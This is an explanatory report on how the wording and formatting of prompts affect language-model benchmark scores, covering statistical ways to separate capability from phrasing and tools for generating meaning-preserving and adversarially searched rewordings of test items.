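# Separating what a language model can do from how the question is worded: generating and calibrating adversarial prompt sets

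## Why one test score mixes ability and wording

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and generates text that continues or answers it. Developers and outside evaluators measure these models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and they usually publish one score per model, the share of questions it answered correctly. That score depends both on what the model can do and on how the questions are phrased and laid out, and rephrasing them can change it by a little or a lot. To separate the two influences, evaluators give a model the same questions in many wordings, including some they searched for because the model fails on them, and then estimate how much each influence contributes to the result.

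### From question to score

An item is a test question or task with a known correct answer, independent of how it is phrased. A model can only receive an item in a specific phrasing, so the evaluator inserts it into a template, the reusable part of a prompt that holds the instructions, layout and answer format. The resulting prompt is called a wording, or variant, of the item. A grader, which may be a simple rule, a program or another language model, decides whether the model's answer is correct, and the evaluator averages the marks over all items.

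A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At zero the software always takes the most probable fragment, and at higher values it more often takes a less probable one. A repeated run, meaning the same wording put to the same model under the same settings, can therefore end in a different answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government AI evaluators, calls each such attempt a trial and warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because a provider processes requests in batches. An evaluator who sees an answer change after a rewording needs several runs of both wordings before attributing the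 change to the wording.

A small arithmetic item makes this concrete. The correct answer is 69 in every row.

| Wording | Text that the model receives | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| W0 | A shop sells pencils in boxes of 12. Mara buys 7 boxes and gives 15 of the pencils to her class. How many of the pencils does she keep? | Nothing (the original) |
| W1 | PROBLEM: A shop sells pencils in boxes of 12. Mara buys 7 boxes and gives 15 of the pencils to her class. How many of the pencils does she keep? RESULT: | Layout |
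| W2 | Mara bought seven boxes of pencils, with 12 pencils in each box. After giving her class 15 of the pencils, how many of them did she still have? | Vocabulary and sentence structure |
| W3 | How many pencils does Mara keep if she buys 7 boxes of 12 and gives 15 of the pencils to her class? | Order, with the question first |
| W4 | A shop sells pencils in boxes of 12. Mara buys 7 boxes and gives 15 of the pencils to her class. How many of the pencils does she keep? Reply with a number and nothing else. | Instruction about the answer |

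All four rewordings are meaning-preserving, that is, they don't change the correct answer or the information needed to reach it. Dropping "of 12" from W3 would break that condition, because nobody could then work out the answer.

Suppose an evaluator runs each wording ten times on a model and counts 10 correct answers for W0, 9 for W1, 10 for W2, 6 for W3 and 3 for W4. The model scores 100% with the original wording, 30% with W4 and 76% averaged over all five, although every wording requires the same arithmetic. The low W4 score has a fairly innocent explanation, which is that W4 stops the model from writing out its working. Whether that should count against the model depends on what the evaluator wanted to know. W0 and W1 differ by one answer in ten, and repeated runs of a single wording could easily differ by that much.

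Making a test longer only partly removes the effect of wording. Quirks of phrasing in individual items tend to cancel out, because they hurt the model on some items and help it on others. But the template is usually the same for every item, so its overall effect stays in the average however many items the test contains. For example, suppose a model would average 80% across a wide range of reasonable templates but scores 72% with the one the benchmark uses. Going from 100 items to 10,000 cuts the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) from about 4.5 percentage points to less than half a point, but the estimate still converges on 72% rather than 80%.

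*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The two have different margins of error, and evaluators often report one figure without specifying which they mean. The model's accuracy on the same questions worded differently is a third quantity, and data from a single template provide no information about it.

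### How the problem came to light

Researchers knew that a good prompt could improve a model's answers long before they treated this as a measurement problem. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) put prompt sensitivity first among three hard problems in evaluating language models. They asked whether an evaluator is measuring something intrinsic to the model or an artifact of the prompt. Their example was the question, raised by a study of ChatGPT's behaviour over time, of whether the system was getting worse. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability. It had begun to respond differently to certain prompts, and users needed slightly different ones to get the same performance.

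In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt and changed only its formatting: capital letters in field labels, the punctuation after them, the spacing, and the style of list numbering. Across 53 tasks, with ten randomly sampled formats per task, the median gap between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an openly available model that newer ones have long since overtaken, so that figure is weak evidence about current systems.

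The same study found that how well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time. Comparing models on an identical prompt can therefore be unfair, because the prompt may happen to suit one model better than another.

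*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) extended the question from formatting to instructions. Popular benchmarks at the time tested every model with a single instruction template per task. The team used GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase those templates and had people check the results. About 90% passed for one benchmark and 84% for another, leaving roughly 175 to 240 valid templates per task. The study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million model answers.

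To see whether the templates agreed about which models were better, they used a statistic called Kendall's W. If m templates each rank n models, and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, then

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)),

where R̄ is the mean of those sums. Two templates that put three models in the same order give rank sums of 2, 4 and 6, and W comes to 1. If they put the models in opposite orders, every sum is 4 and W is 0. For the 25 tasks with machine-generated paraphrases, W ran from 0.27 to 0.87, and in 15 of them the team could find a pair of valid templates whose rankings disagreed more than they agreed. On one task a model called T0pp came first under one template and ninth under another.

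Some of the edits behind such swings were tiny. In a task that asked for a word without a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a bigger model of the same family, by 46. Because the same edit can have opposite effects on two models, it is hard to give each wording a single difficulty.

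Mizrahi and colleagues checked whether the inconsistency arose because the models had seen some of the paraphrases in training. It remained when they used templates that people had written after the models were trained. Grading is harder to rule out as a cause. On many tasks, they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected string exactly, so a template that led a model to answer correctly in an unexpected form would have lowered the model's score. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the sensitivity in such studies to this kind of grading.

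Mizrahi and colleagues recommended testing with many templates and choosing the summary that fits the evaluator's purpose. A company that will build one fixed prompt into a product can use the model's maximum performance over templates, provided it confirms the best template on fresh items. They recommended average performance for a developer describing a new model. They also proposed a combined score, the maximum multiplied by a "saturation" term, which is 1 minus the gap between maximum and average. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B reached 0.74 with its best template and averaged 0.17, so its saturation was 0.43 and its combined score about 0.32. The choice of summary therefore determines whether it looks like one of the best models in the study at rhyming or a poor one.

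Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that prompt sensitivity confounds estimates of capability. A confounder is a factor that affects the measured result along with the thing of interest, so an observer who sees only the result can't separate the two. They worried mainly about underestimating capability, since nobody can guarantee that a given prompt is the best one for a task, and a low score may reflect a poor prompt. They cited GPT-4's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, which rose from 53.9% to 84.3% with special prompting and a tool for running code. That gain can't be attributed to wording alone, because the tool adds an ability that no rewording could supply.

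A score from a benchmark's published template can also overstate how well a model copes with the same task in other people's words. In small-scale tests of four OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the benchmark's original instruction beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. Anwar and colleagues doubted that anyone could remove prompt sensitivity completely and asked that evaluations at least account for it. Evaluations of newer models still need to do so. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that these models' averages are fairly steady, but many individual answers flip with the phrasing.

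### What "adversarial" and "calibration" mean

In this report, an adversarial wording is a meaning-preserving wording of an ordinary test item, such as the one about Mara's pencils, that somebody found by searching for wordings on which the model fails. This involves no rule-breaking, whereas "adversarial" testing in AI safety work often means trying to make a model break its rules, for example by tricking it into giving instructions for a weapon. Government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science use the word in that safety sense when they exclude "adversarial probing" of safeguards from the scope of their guide. Faghih and colleagues use it differently again, contrasting adversarial changes with meaning-preserving ones, while an adversarial wording in this report must preserve meaning.

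Searching for wordings that make a model fail finds weaknesses that a handful of ordinary paraphrases would miss, but it distorts the score. If a model answers any given rewording correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, a search that tries 20 wordings per item will find at least one failure on 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of the items. Scored on the worst wording found for each item, the model gets 36%, and with 40 wordings it gets 13%, although its ability has not changed. In practice, a model's results on different wordings of the same item tend to be correlated, so real scores would fall less steeply. A score on adversarial wordings means little unless the search budget is reported with it, and some of the failures may be due to chance in a single run.

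Adversarial prompt sets need calibration, which here means putting tests on a common scale so that results on hard and easy wordings are comparable, much as examination boards adjust marks when a paper is harder than last year's. The statistical models in the NIST report on accuracy come close to this because they estimate the capability of models and the difficulty of questions together. Machine-learning researchers also use "calibrating" to mean correcting the probabilities a model assigns to different answers, for instance when it tends to favor option A. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), calibration is the match between confidence and success, so a well-calibrated system that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. A model can be well calibrated in this last sense and still change its answer whenever the wording changes.

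### The steps of the procedure

The evaluator first states the target quantity, the number the evaluation is meant to estimate, such as mean accuracy over a stated population of wordings. The evaluator then produces rewordings, some sampled to resemble ordinary use and some found by search, and discards any that change the task. The grader must not mistake a change in an answer's form for a change in its correctness. With repeated runs of each wording, the evaluator can split the variation in scores among items, wordings and chance. The evaluator can also use a reference panel, a fixed and varied group of models that all take the same test, to place models and wordings on one scale. Before attributing a change in score to ability or to wording, the evaluator has to rule out other explanations, such as a model having been trained on one of the wordings. Finally, some items and wordings, called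 anchors, stay the same across versions of the test so that other laboratories, and the same laboratory a year later, can report results on the same scale.

Researchers have published methods for each of these steps, but no agreed standard combines them. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft guide for voluntary use and described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a broader scheme for testing AI systems, was also a draft, open for comment until October. The International Network's guide builds on the January draft and treats prompt format as part of the test protocol, but it does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret the results.

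## Deciding what "capability apart from wording" means

A model has to receive every test item in some wording, so an evaluator can't remove wording from the test. The evaluator can instead choose a rule that combines results from many wordings into one number. Changing the rule can reverse the ranking of two models, so it makes sense to choose the rule before writing any rewordings.

### Four target quantities

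Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that a model answers item i correctly when it receives wording j. It is a probability because repeated runs can differ. Suppose for now that each wording is a template and that the evaluator tests all n items with every template. Four quantities are then enough for most purposes.

| Target quantity | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ pᵢⱼ, with weights wⱼ that add up to 1 | Predicting results in typical use |
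| Best case | maxⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢⱼ | Ruling out a dangerous ability |
| Worst case | minⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢⱼ | Guaranteeing reliability |
| Latent ability | θ in pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − bᵢ − cⱼ))) | Ranking models, including models that took different tests |

The weight wⱼ is the share of prompts in the evaluator's target population that resemble wording j. In the last row, θ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the item's difficulty and cⱼ is the wording's severity, all on the same scale. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the sum of difficulty and severity.

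Suppose model A scores 80% with each of ten wordings, and model B scores 90% with eight of them and 50% with the other two. With equal weights, B leads on the mean (82% to 80%) and on the best case (90% to 80%), while A leads on the worst case (80% to 50%). B falls behind on the mean if more than a quarter of real prompts resemble its two weak wordings, since its mean is (90 − 40w)% when their share is w. With equal weights, the combined score that Mizrahi and colleagues proposed, maximum times saturation, also favors B, by 0.83 to 0.80. They recommend it for choosing a model for uses such as a multi-purpose chatbot, but A is still the better choice for a buyer who cannot accept 50% on some wordings.

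For a dangerous ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, the evaluator wants the model's best score across all wordings rather than its average, because someone who wants that help can keep trying wordings and needs only one that works. The highest score observed so far is only a lower bound on that best score, since an untried wording might produce a higher one. A reliability guarantee depends instead on the worst score across all wordings, and the lowest observed score is only an upper bound on it.

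Latent ability is harder to interpret, because its scale has no natural zero and a value of 1.2 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values. It can also disagree with accuracy. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if the statistical model lets some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. When they estimated both quantities for seven small models, the rankings mostly agreed. But on a task about recognizing sarcasm, one model's lead was much larger in ability than in accuracy, because it happened to do well on the harder questions. Another difficulty is that no single severity per wording can describe both model A and model B, since two of the wordings lower B's score by 40 points and leave A's unchanged.

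Evaluators can also pick the best and worst template separately for each item, which gives different numbers. Suppose a test has two items and two templates, and the model solves item 1 only with the first template and item 2 only with the second. The model scores 50% with each template, so the gap between the best and worst template is zero. But it solves both items with the better template for each and neither with the worse one, so the item-by-item gap is 100 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) notes that the gap between templates can never exceed the item-by-item gap, since the maximum of averages is at most the average of maxima. The gap between templates matters to a company that will run everything through one fixed template, while the item-by-item figures are relevant when users phrase every question afresh.

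Faghih and colleagues look at each question across its paraphrases. A model's "maximum capability" is the share of questions it gets right in at least one paraphrase, and its "reliable capability" is the share it gets right in every paraphrase. They call the difference the reliability gap. Their procedure discards paraphrases that fail a check on meaning, so the number left can vary from question to question. A question with more remaining paraphrases gives the model more chances both to fail at least once and to succeed at least once.

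### The search behind a worst or best case

The search budget matters just as much for a model that rarely fails. If a model has an independent 98% chance of answering each wording of an item correctly, it gets all 10 wordings right on 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of the items, but all 50 right on only 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Two laboratories could test the same model with equally fair wordings and publish worst-case scores of 82% and 36% because one tried 10 wordings per item and the other tried 50.

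An evaluator who wants a reliability figure that converges with more testing can estimate a failure rate instead. If a model passes on all 50 wordings drawn independently from a stated population, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 6% of such wordings, though not that it never fails.

The case for reporting the worst wording anyway comes from Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They argued that users can't be expected to craft good prompts, so evaluators should report a lower bound on what a user might get. Earlier studies had reworded the general instruction and kept the individual questions fixed, whereas real users mix the two. Cao and colleagues therefore took whole user requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected these by hand. A version of GPT-4 compared each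 model's answer with a reference answer and estimated the chance that the model's was better. These are open-ended requests without a single correct answer, so the scores are win rates (in percent) rather than accuracies. Two of the seven models illustrate the problem of choosing a summary:

| Model | Original wording | Average of 11 wordings | Best wording per request | Worst wording per request |
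|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2 | 29.2 | 54.9 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-it | 29.6 | 31.0 | 62.4 | 8.7 |

Llama scores higher than Gemma on the original wording and slightly higher on the worst wording, but Gemma scores higher on the average and on the best wording. Both models are old, but their real data show the same pattern as models A and B.

The worst-wording column is a lower bound only for the eleven wordings the team tried, and a twelfth could score lower. Taking the lowest of eleven scores also tends to select one that noise in the answers or grading has pushed down, so some of the fall from 29 to 9 may be chance.

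Cao and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the worst wording and didn't find one. Almost no wording was the worst for all seven models. Even within the Llama family, the models shared a worst wording on only 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models did so on 13%. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, didn't predict which wordings would do badly. Because the worst wordings for one model can't be assumed to be the worst for another, a fair comparison of worst cases needs a separate search on each model with the same budget.

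Best-case scores are open to selective reporting. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested about 40 prompts per task on embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare them. Adversarially chosen prompts could put any of the models in first place, including those that came last with the benchmark's default prompt. Embedding models don't write answers, but a developer who picks the prompts for a chatbot comparison has the same opportunity to favor one model.

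Luck also inflates best-case scores. A model that guesses randomly and independently on ten wordings of a four-option multiple-choice question has a 94% chance of getting at least one right. Faghih and colleagues treat success on any paraphrase as a sign that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably. That interpretation is fairly safe for their open-ended questions, where guesses seldom succeed, but it wouldn't be for multiple choice.

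Measures of stability have the opposite problem. An item that a model gets wrong in every wording shows no variation, so a very weak model can look robust. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* therefore also measures sensitivity on only the "solvable" items, those that the model gets right with at least one template. This is sensible, but each model then has its own set of solvable items, and the set grows as the evaluator adds templates.

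### Why one set of phrasings can't reveal the capability

Jo and Wilson start from classical test theory, an account of exam results from the early twentieth century in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. They argue that nearly all AI benchmarks rely on this theory without acknowledging it, because reporting average accuracy amounts to treating each answer as a noisy but unbiased measurement. Averaging removes error only if the error is random, and the effect of a phrasing isn't. So they add a term for it:

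score = θ + s(x) + ε

Here θ is the capability the evaluator wants to know, x is the phrasing, s(x) is the systematic shift that this phrasing causes, and ε is random error that averages zero. (A fuller version has further terms for settings such as temperature and for the surrounding context.)

The trouble is that θ and s(x) only ever appear as a sum. Suppose that the scores for phrasing x follow a normal distribution with mean θ + s(x) and variance σ². Pick any constant c, and define a second pair of values:

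θ′ = θ + c and s′(x) = s(x) − c

Adding θ′ and s′(x) gives θ′ + s′(x) = θ + c + s(x) − c = θ + s(x), for every phrasing x. Both pairs therefore predict the same distribution of scores, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Statisticians say that θ is not identifiable. For example, if a model scores 72% with a benchmark's published template, its capability might be 80%, with the template lowering its score by 8 points, or 65%, with the template raising it by 7.

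Adding more items won't separate θ from s, and neither will adding more phrasings if they aren't independent, for example because one person wrote them all in the same style. The average effect of that style can be assigned to either θ or s. Benchmarks usually have this problem because their curators write a single phrasing of each question instead of sampling from the many ways people would phrase it.

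To pin down the constant, Jo and Wilson assume that s(x) averages zero over the "natural" phrasings of each question. If the evaluator draws phrasings independently from that population, the average score on a question converges on its θ. They also give a bound on how many phrasings this takes. To come within a distance d of θ with probability at least 1 − δ, leaving aside the random error ε, it is enough to use

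m ≥ (2σₛ² / d²) ln(2/δ)

phrasings, where σₛ is the spread of the phrasing effects, provided that extreme effects are no more common than in a normal distribution. With a spread of 20 points, getting within 10 points with 95% probability takes 30 phrasings. That is for one question. An average over hundreds of questions needs far fewer phrasings of each, because the errors tend to cancel.

We define θ as the mean accuracy over the chosen population of wordings (the first row of the table of target quantities) by assuming that the effects of natural phrasings average zero. No experiment could confirm this assumption, because it is part of the definition. Choosing the population is therefore also part of defining the capability.

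In the item about Mara's pencils, θ changes with the evaluator's choice of wordings and weights, even though the model's answers stay the same. The model scored 100%, 90%, 100%, 60% and 30% with wordings W0 to W4. If all five count equally as natural, θ is 76%, and the question-first wording, W3, scores 16 points below that. If the evaluator decides that W4, which asks for a bare number, is not a natural way to ask, θ rises to 87.5% and W3 is 27.5 points below it. If half of all users want a bare number, θ falls to about 59% and W3 becomes slightly easier than average.

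Jo and Wilson tested how far accuracy on a benchmark's published wording differs from average accuracy over many rewordings. They used seven openly available models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and eight tasks, four of simple word puzzles and four of reasoning. They gave each question in 20 rewordings, mostly from a set built by Mizrahi and colleagues, and ran the original wording 20 times for comparison. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, accuracy on the original wording was a biased estimate of accuracy over the rewordings, by as much as 15 points.

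They then tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini, which newer models have since replaced, on a film-recommendation task and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The largest bias in these tests was 8 points, for gpt-4.1-mini on film recommendations. Accuracy on individual questions varied more than the averages did, typically shifting by 0 to 30 points between wordings for these two models and by 10 to 50 points for the small models.

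The experiments show that the published wording can be unrepresentative, but the measured bias is probably larger than the effect of wording alone. The team also shuffled the order of answer options, which may account for some of the bias. Some rewordings may also have changed the question. In one example printed in the paper, the original question offered "beer" and "wear" as possible rhymes for "declare", but the reworded version offers "bear" and "wear". Unless that is a misprint, the reworded question has two right answers. Jo and Wilson themselves treat their sensitivity figures as an upper bound for this kind of reason.

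### Competence and performance

Mean accuracy over a population of wordings describes behavior. Many people use "capability" to mean something that underlies the behavior and doesn't change with the wording. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call the underlying capacity "competence" and its expression on a particular occasion "performance". In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to explain why a single test result, pass or fail, doesn't establish whether a capacity exists. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the question, and a model may fail because of the prompt's format or a limit on its output.

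Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, without reference to knowledge. They call anything else that lowers performance an auxiliary factor. Wording W4 introduces one by stopping the model from writing out its working. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical results showing that models of the standard design can't solve many multi-step problems in a single pass, without intermediate text. On their account, the 30% score with W4 reflects a limit on computation and is weak evidence of whether the model can do the arithmetic.

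If competence is what a model shows under ideal conditions, its best-case performance seems a natural way to estimate it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, instead looked for competence in the probabilities from which a model generates its text. To test whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs, a researcher can ask it which word should follow "The keys to the cabinet", or feed in only those five words and check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is".

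Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions in a prompt. They ran four experiments: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two endings, judging whether a sentence is good English, and picking the better of two sentences. They used six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families and three styles of question. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, and the two methods agreed less as the task and the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. They concluded that failure on such prompts isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of grammar. They suggested that anyone who wants to distinguish competence from performance in language models could treat the information in the probabilities as competence and the answers to prompts as performance.

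Comparing probabilities directly works better for grammar than for most of what benchmarks test. The answer to a multi-step problem often depends on text that the model has yet to write, and Hu and Levy accept that prompting is useful there. Many companies also hide the probabilities. OpenAI withdrew access to them for one of its models two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted. Wording still affects this method, because the probability of a sentence depends on its words. A researcher who compares "is" and "are" after one opening phrase would have to repeat the comparison with other opening phrases.

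The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. As Hu and Levy read him, a model's probabilities follow mechanically from its design, training and input, so its behavior directly reflects its competence. On this view, extra time can help a person who slips up in a long sentence, but not a model. That last point now looks wrong for reasoning models. Millière and Rathkopf describe some that fail a problem when limited to a short chain of working but solve it when allowed a longer one.

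### Ability as success when the model "tries"

If competence means success under ideal conditions, a model could count as competent just because the prompt contains the answer. An evaluator could add "the answer is 69" to the pencil question, and the model would succeed every time. Philosophers have tried to solve this problem by adapting an old analysis of human ability, which holds that a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. In the adapted version, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions (the prompting strategy, the temperature and so on), it reliably succeeds on the questions where it "tries" to do X.

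"Trying" is shorthand for a test of behavior, so an evaluator can use this analysis without believing that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to do the pencil arithmetic if its answer changes when the evaluator changes something that matters, such as 7 boxes to 8, and stays the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't, such as the phrasing. A model that copies 69 from the prompt fails this test because it would still answer 69 if the number of boxes changed. The evaluator discards the answers that fail and calculates the success rate on the rest. The analysis also supports giving different models different prompts, as long as each model is trying, because a shared prompt may hinder one model more than another.

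For anyone studying wording, though, the test discards relevant evidence, because it counts an answer that flips when the phrasing changes as a failure to try. Suppose that, of 100 items, a model gets 60 right in every wording, gives the same wrong answer in every wording on 10, and flips on the remaining 30, where it is right half the time. Its mean accuracy is 75%. Its success rate when "trying" is 60 out of 70, or 86%, which leaves out the sensitivity to wording that the evaluator set out to measure. The philosophers behind the analysis warn against relying on it where a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and they offer the behavioral test as one option among several. An evaluator who uses the test should at least publish the share of answers discarded, which here is 30%.

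None of this requires a capability to be a thing inside the model. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) discusses three accounts of what makes a test measure what it is meant to measure. The most demanding holds that an attribute such as reasoning must exist in the model and cause its scores. The paper objects that it isn't clear what it would mean for a language model to possess such an attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. It prefers an account in which a capability gets its meaning from a network of relations to other capabilities and to observable results. On that view, it is reasonable to talk about capabilities because this helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do. The same standard can apply to θ, so an estimate of capability apart from wording is useful if it predicts how the model will do on wordings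 nobody has tried.

### Is coping with varied wording part of the capability?

A skeptic could object to separating capability from wording at all. Language models are meant to respond to language, and someone who can solve a problem only when it is phrased a particular way hasn't fully understood it. On this view, handling different wordings is part of the capability being measured, just as handling traffic is part of what a driving test measures.

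Millière and Rathkopf describe one such argument, about reasoning by analogy. One group of researchers found that language models match or beat average human performance on letter puzzles, such as working out what happens to MNO if ABC becomes ABE. Another group shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which isn't analogy and which models do badly without a tool for running code. Shuffling the alphabet changes the task as well as the wording, but the same logic applies to rewording. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question.

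Under this criterion, whether trouble with wording counts against a model depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model can do two-step arithmetic, untangling a sentence that puts the question first is an auxiliary demand, and a low score with W3 doesn't refute the claim. If the claim is that the model can answer customers' questions about their orders, reading whatever customers type is most of the job, and the same score counts fully against the claim. In a test of reading comprehension, even a rewording that keeps the correct answer may change how much of the tested skill the item requires. So the skeptic is right about many claims based on benchmark scores, particularly claims about how useful a product will be, but wrong about narrower ones.

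This reply can be abused, because an evaluator who waits for the results can call every failure auxiliary, and then nothing would count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Evaluators can prevent this by writing down the claim, the population of wordings and the conditions before they test the model. For example, they might write "mean accuracy on two-step arithmetic problems, over phrasings that fluent adult speakers would use, with room to write out the working". Under that description W3 counts and W4 doesn't, whatever the model scores on them.

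## Producing the reworded prompts

After defining the claim and the population of wordings, the evaluator has to produce the wordings. The evaluator can draw them at random, search efficiently for the best and worst prompt formats, or run an adversarial search that keeps changing an item until the model fails. Random draws suit an estimate of mean accuracy, while both kinds of search look for extremes.

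### Families of rewording

Most of the changes researchers have tried fall into eight families. The examples use the item about Mara's pencils, which is made multiple-choice to illustrate the change of answer order.

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Layout and separators | "Question: A shop sells..." becomes "QUESTION - A shop sells..." |
| Instruction wording | "Answer the following question." becomes "Solve the problem below." |
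| Paraphrase of the item | "How many of the pencils does she keep?" becomes "How many of them does she have left?" |
| Typos and spacing | "A shop sells pencils" becomes "A shpo sells   pencils" |
| Padding characters | A row of number signs (#####) before and after the prompt |
| Irrelevant context | An extra sentence: "The shop is next to a bakery." |
| Answer order | The options 57, 69, 84, 99 become 99, 57, 69, 84 |
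| Dialect or language | "Una tienda vende lápices en cajas de 12..." |

Some of these rewordings are more likely than others to change the skill being tested. Adding a sentence about a bakery leaves the answer at 69, but ignoring distractions is arguably part of solving word problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam and found that adding a red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 points, although the problem and its verified answer stayed the same. A single figure that combined this drop with the effect of changing a colon would be hard to interpret.

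Translating a prompt raises a similar problem, because a Spanish version also tests whether the model knows Spanish. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) imitates the English of people from different countries by using prompts written in six other languages and translated into English. The translations contain some unusual phrasing, but they are a rough substitute for prompts written by speakers of a dialect.

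Reordering answer options is one of the logic-preserving changes listed in the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026). Because its effect can still be confused with the effect of paraphrasing, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) kept the options in their original order while rewording the questions.

A sampling plan has to state what share of the prompts comes from each family of rewordings, because the shares act as weights in mean accuracy and can change which model scores highest. An evaluator who doesn't choose the shares ends up with accidental ones. For example, if a tool produces 20 layouts and 5 paraphrases of each item and all 25 count equally, layouts get 80% of the weight.

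The plan also needs to state how strong each change is. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that adding more changes of the same type, such as more typos, lowers performance further. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) has a convenient notation that describes each variation by its family, subtype, strength and position (before the prompt, after it or throughout). A description such as "typos, 5% of words, throughout" is much easier to reproduce than "noisy input".

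A company that has records of what its customers type can estimate the shares from them. Without such records, it is safer to publish a score for each family, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Random draws

The simplest method produces wordings without checking how the model performs on them. To vary layout, Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates all the formats they considered plausible. A format consists of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules vary the formatting but keep the words of the labels, so a new format is very unlikely to change the prompt's meaning. The rules also exclude unnatural combinations, such as a line break between a label and its text when the fields share a line. If a new format renames options A and B as I and II, the program also updates any mention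 of them in the instruction.

Paraphrases need a person or a language model to write them. *PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) is a free tool that produces both paraphrases and layout changes. It divides a prompt into the instruction, the format, the demonstrations (worked examples shown to the model) and the item. The user loads a data set, writes a template, chooses which kinds of change apply to which part, and sets the number of variants. Fixed rules produce the layouts and typos. A language model paraphrases the instruction or adds related but unhelpful text to the item. The tool can also change which demonstrations appear and in what order. Combinations multiply quickly (three instructions and three formats give nine prompts per item), so the tool can pick some of them at random and apply each to the whole data set.

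Habba and colleagues tried the tool on nine tasks with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, using 50 items per task and up to 25 variations of each. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions ranged from 20% to 50% across variations. With only 50 items, this range may come mostly from individual answers flipping, which would average out on a longer test, rather than from some templates being reliably better than others. Even if the model had an independent 35% chance of getting each item right in every variation, its accuracy across 25 variations would typically span more than 25 points.

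They also changed one part of the prompt at a time. Editing the demonstrations changed Llama's scores a lot on the science questions but hardly at all on the two other tasks they examined. Changing the format barely affected GPT-4o-mini's scores on the science questions but affected them more on reading comprehension. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a family of edits with little effect on one task can be left out when testing another.

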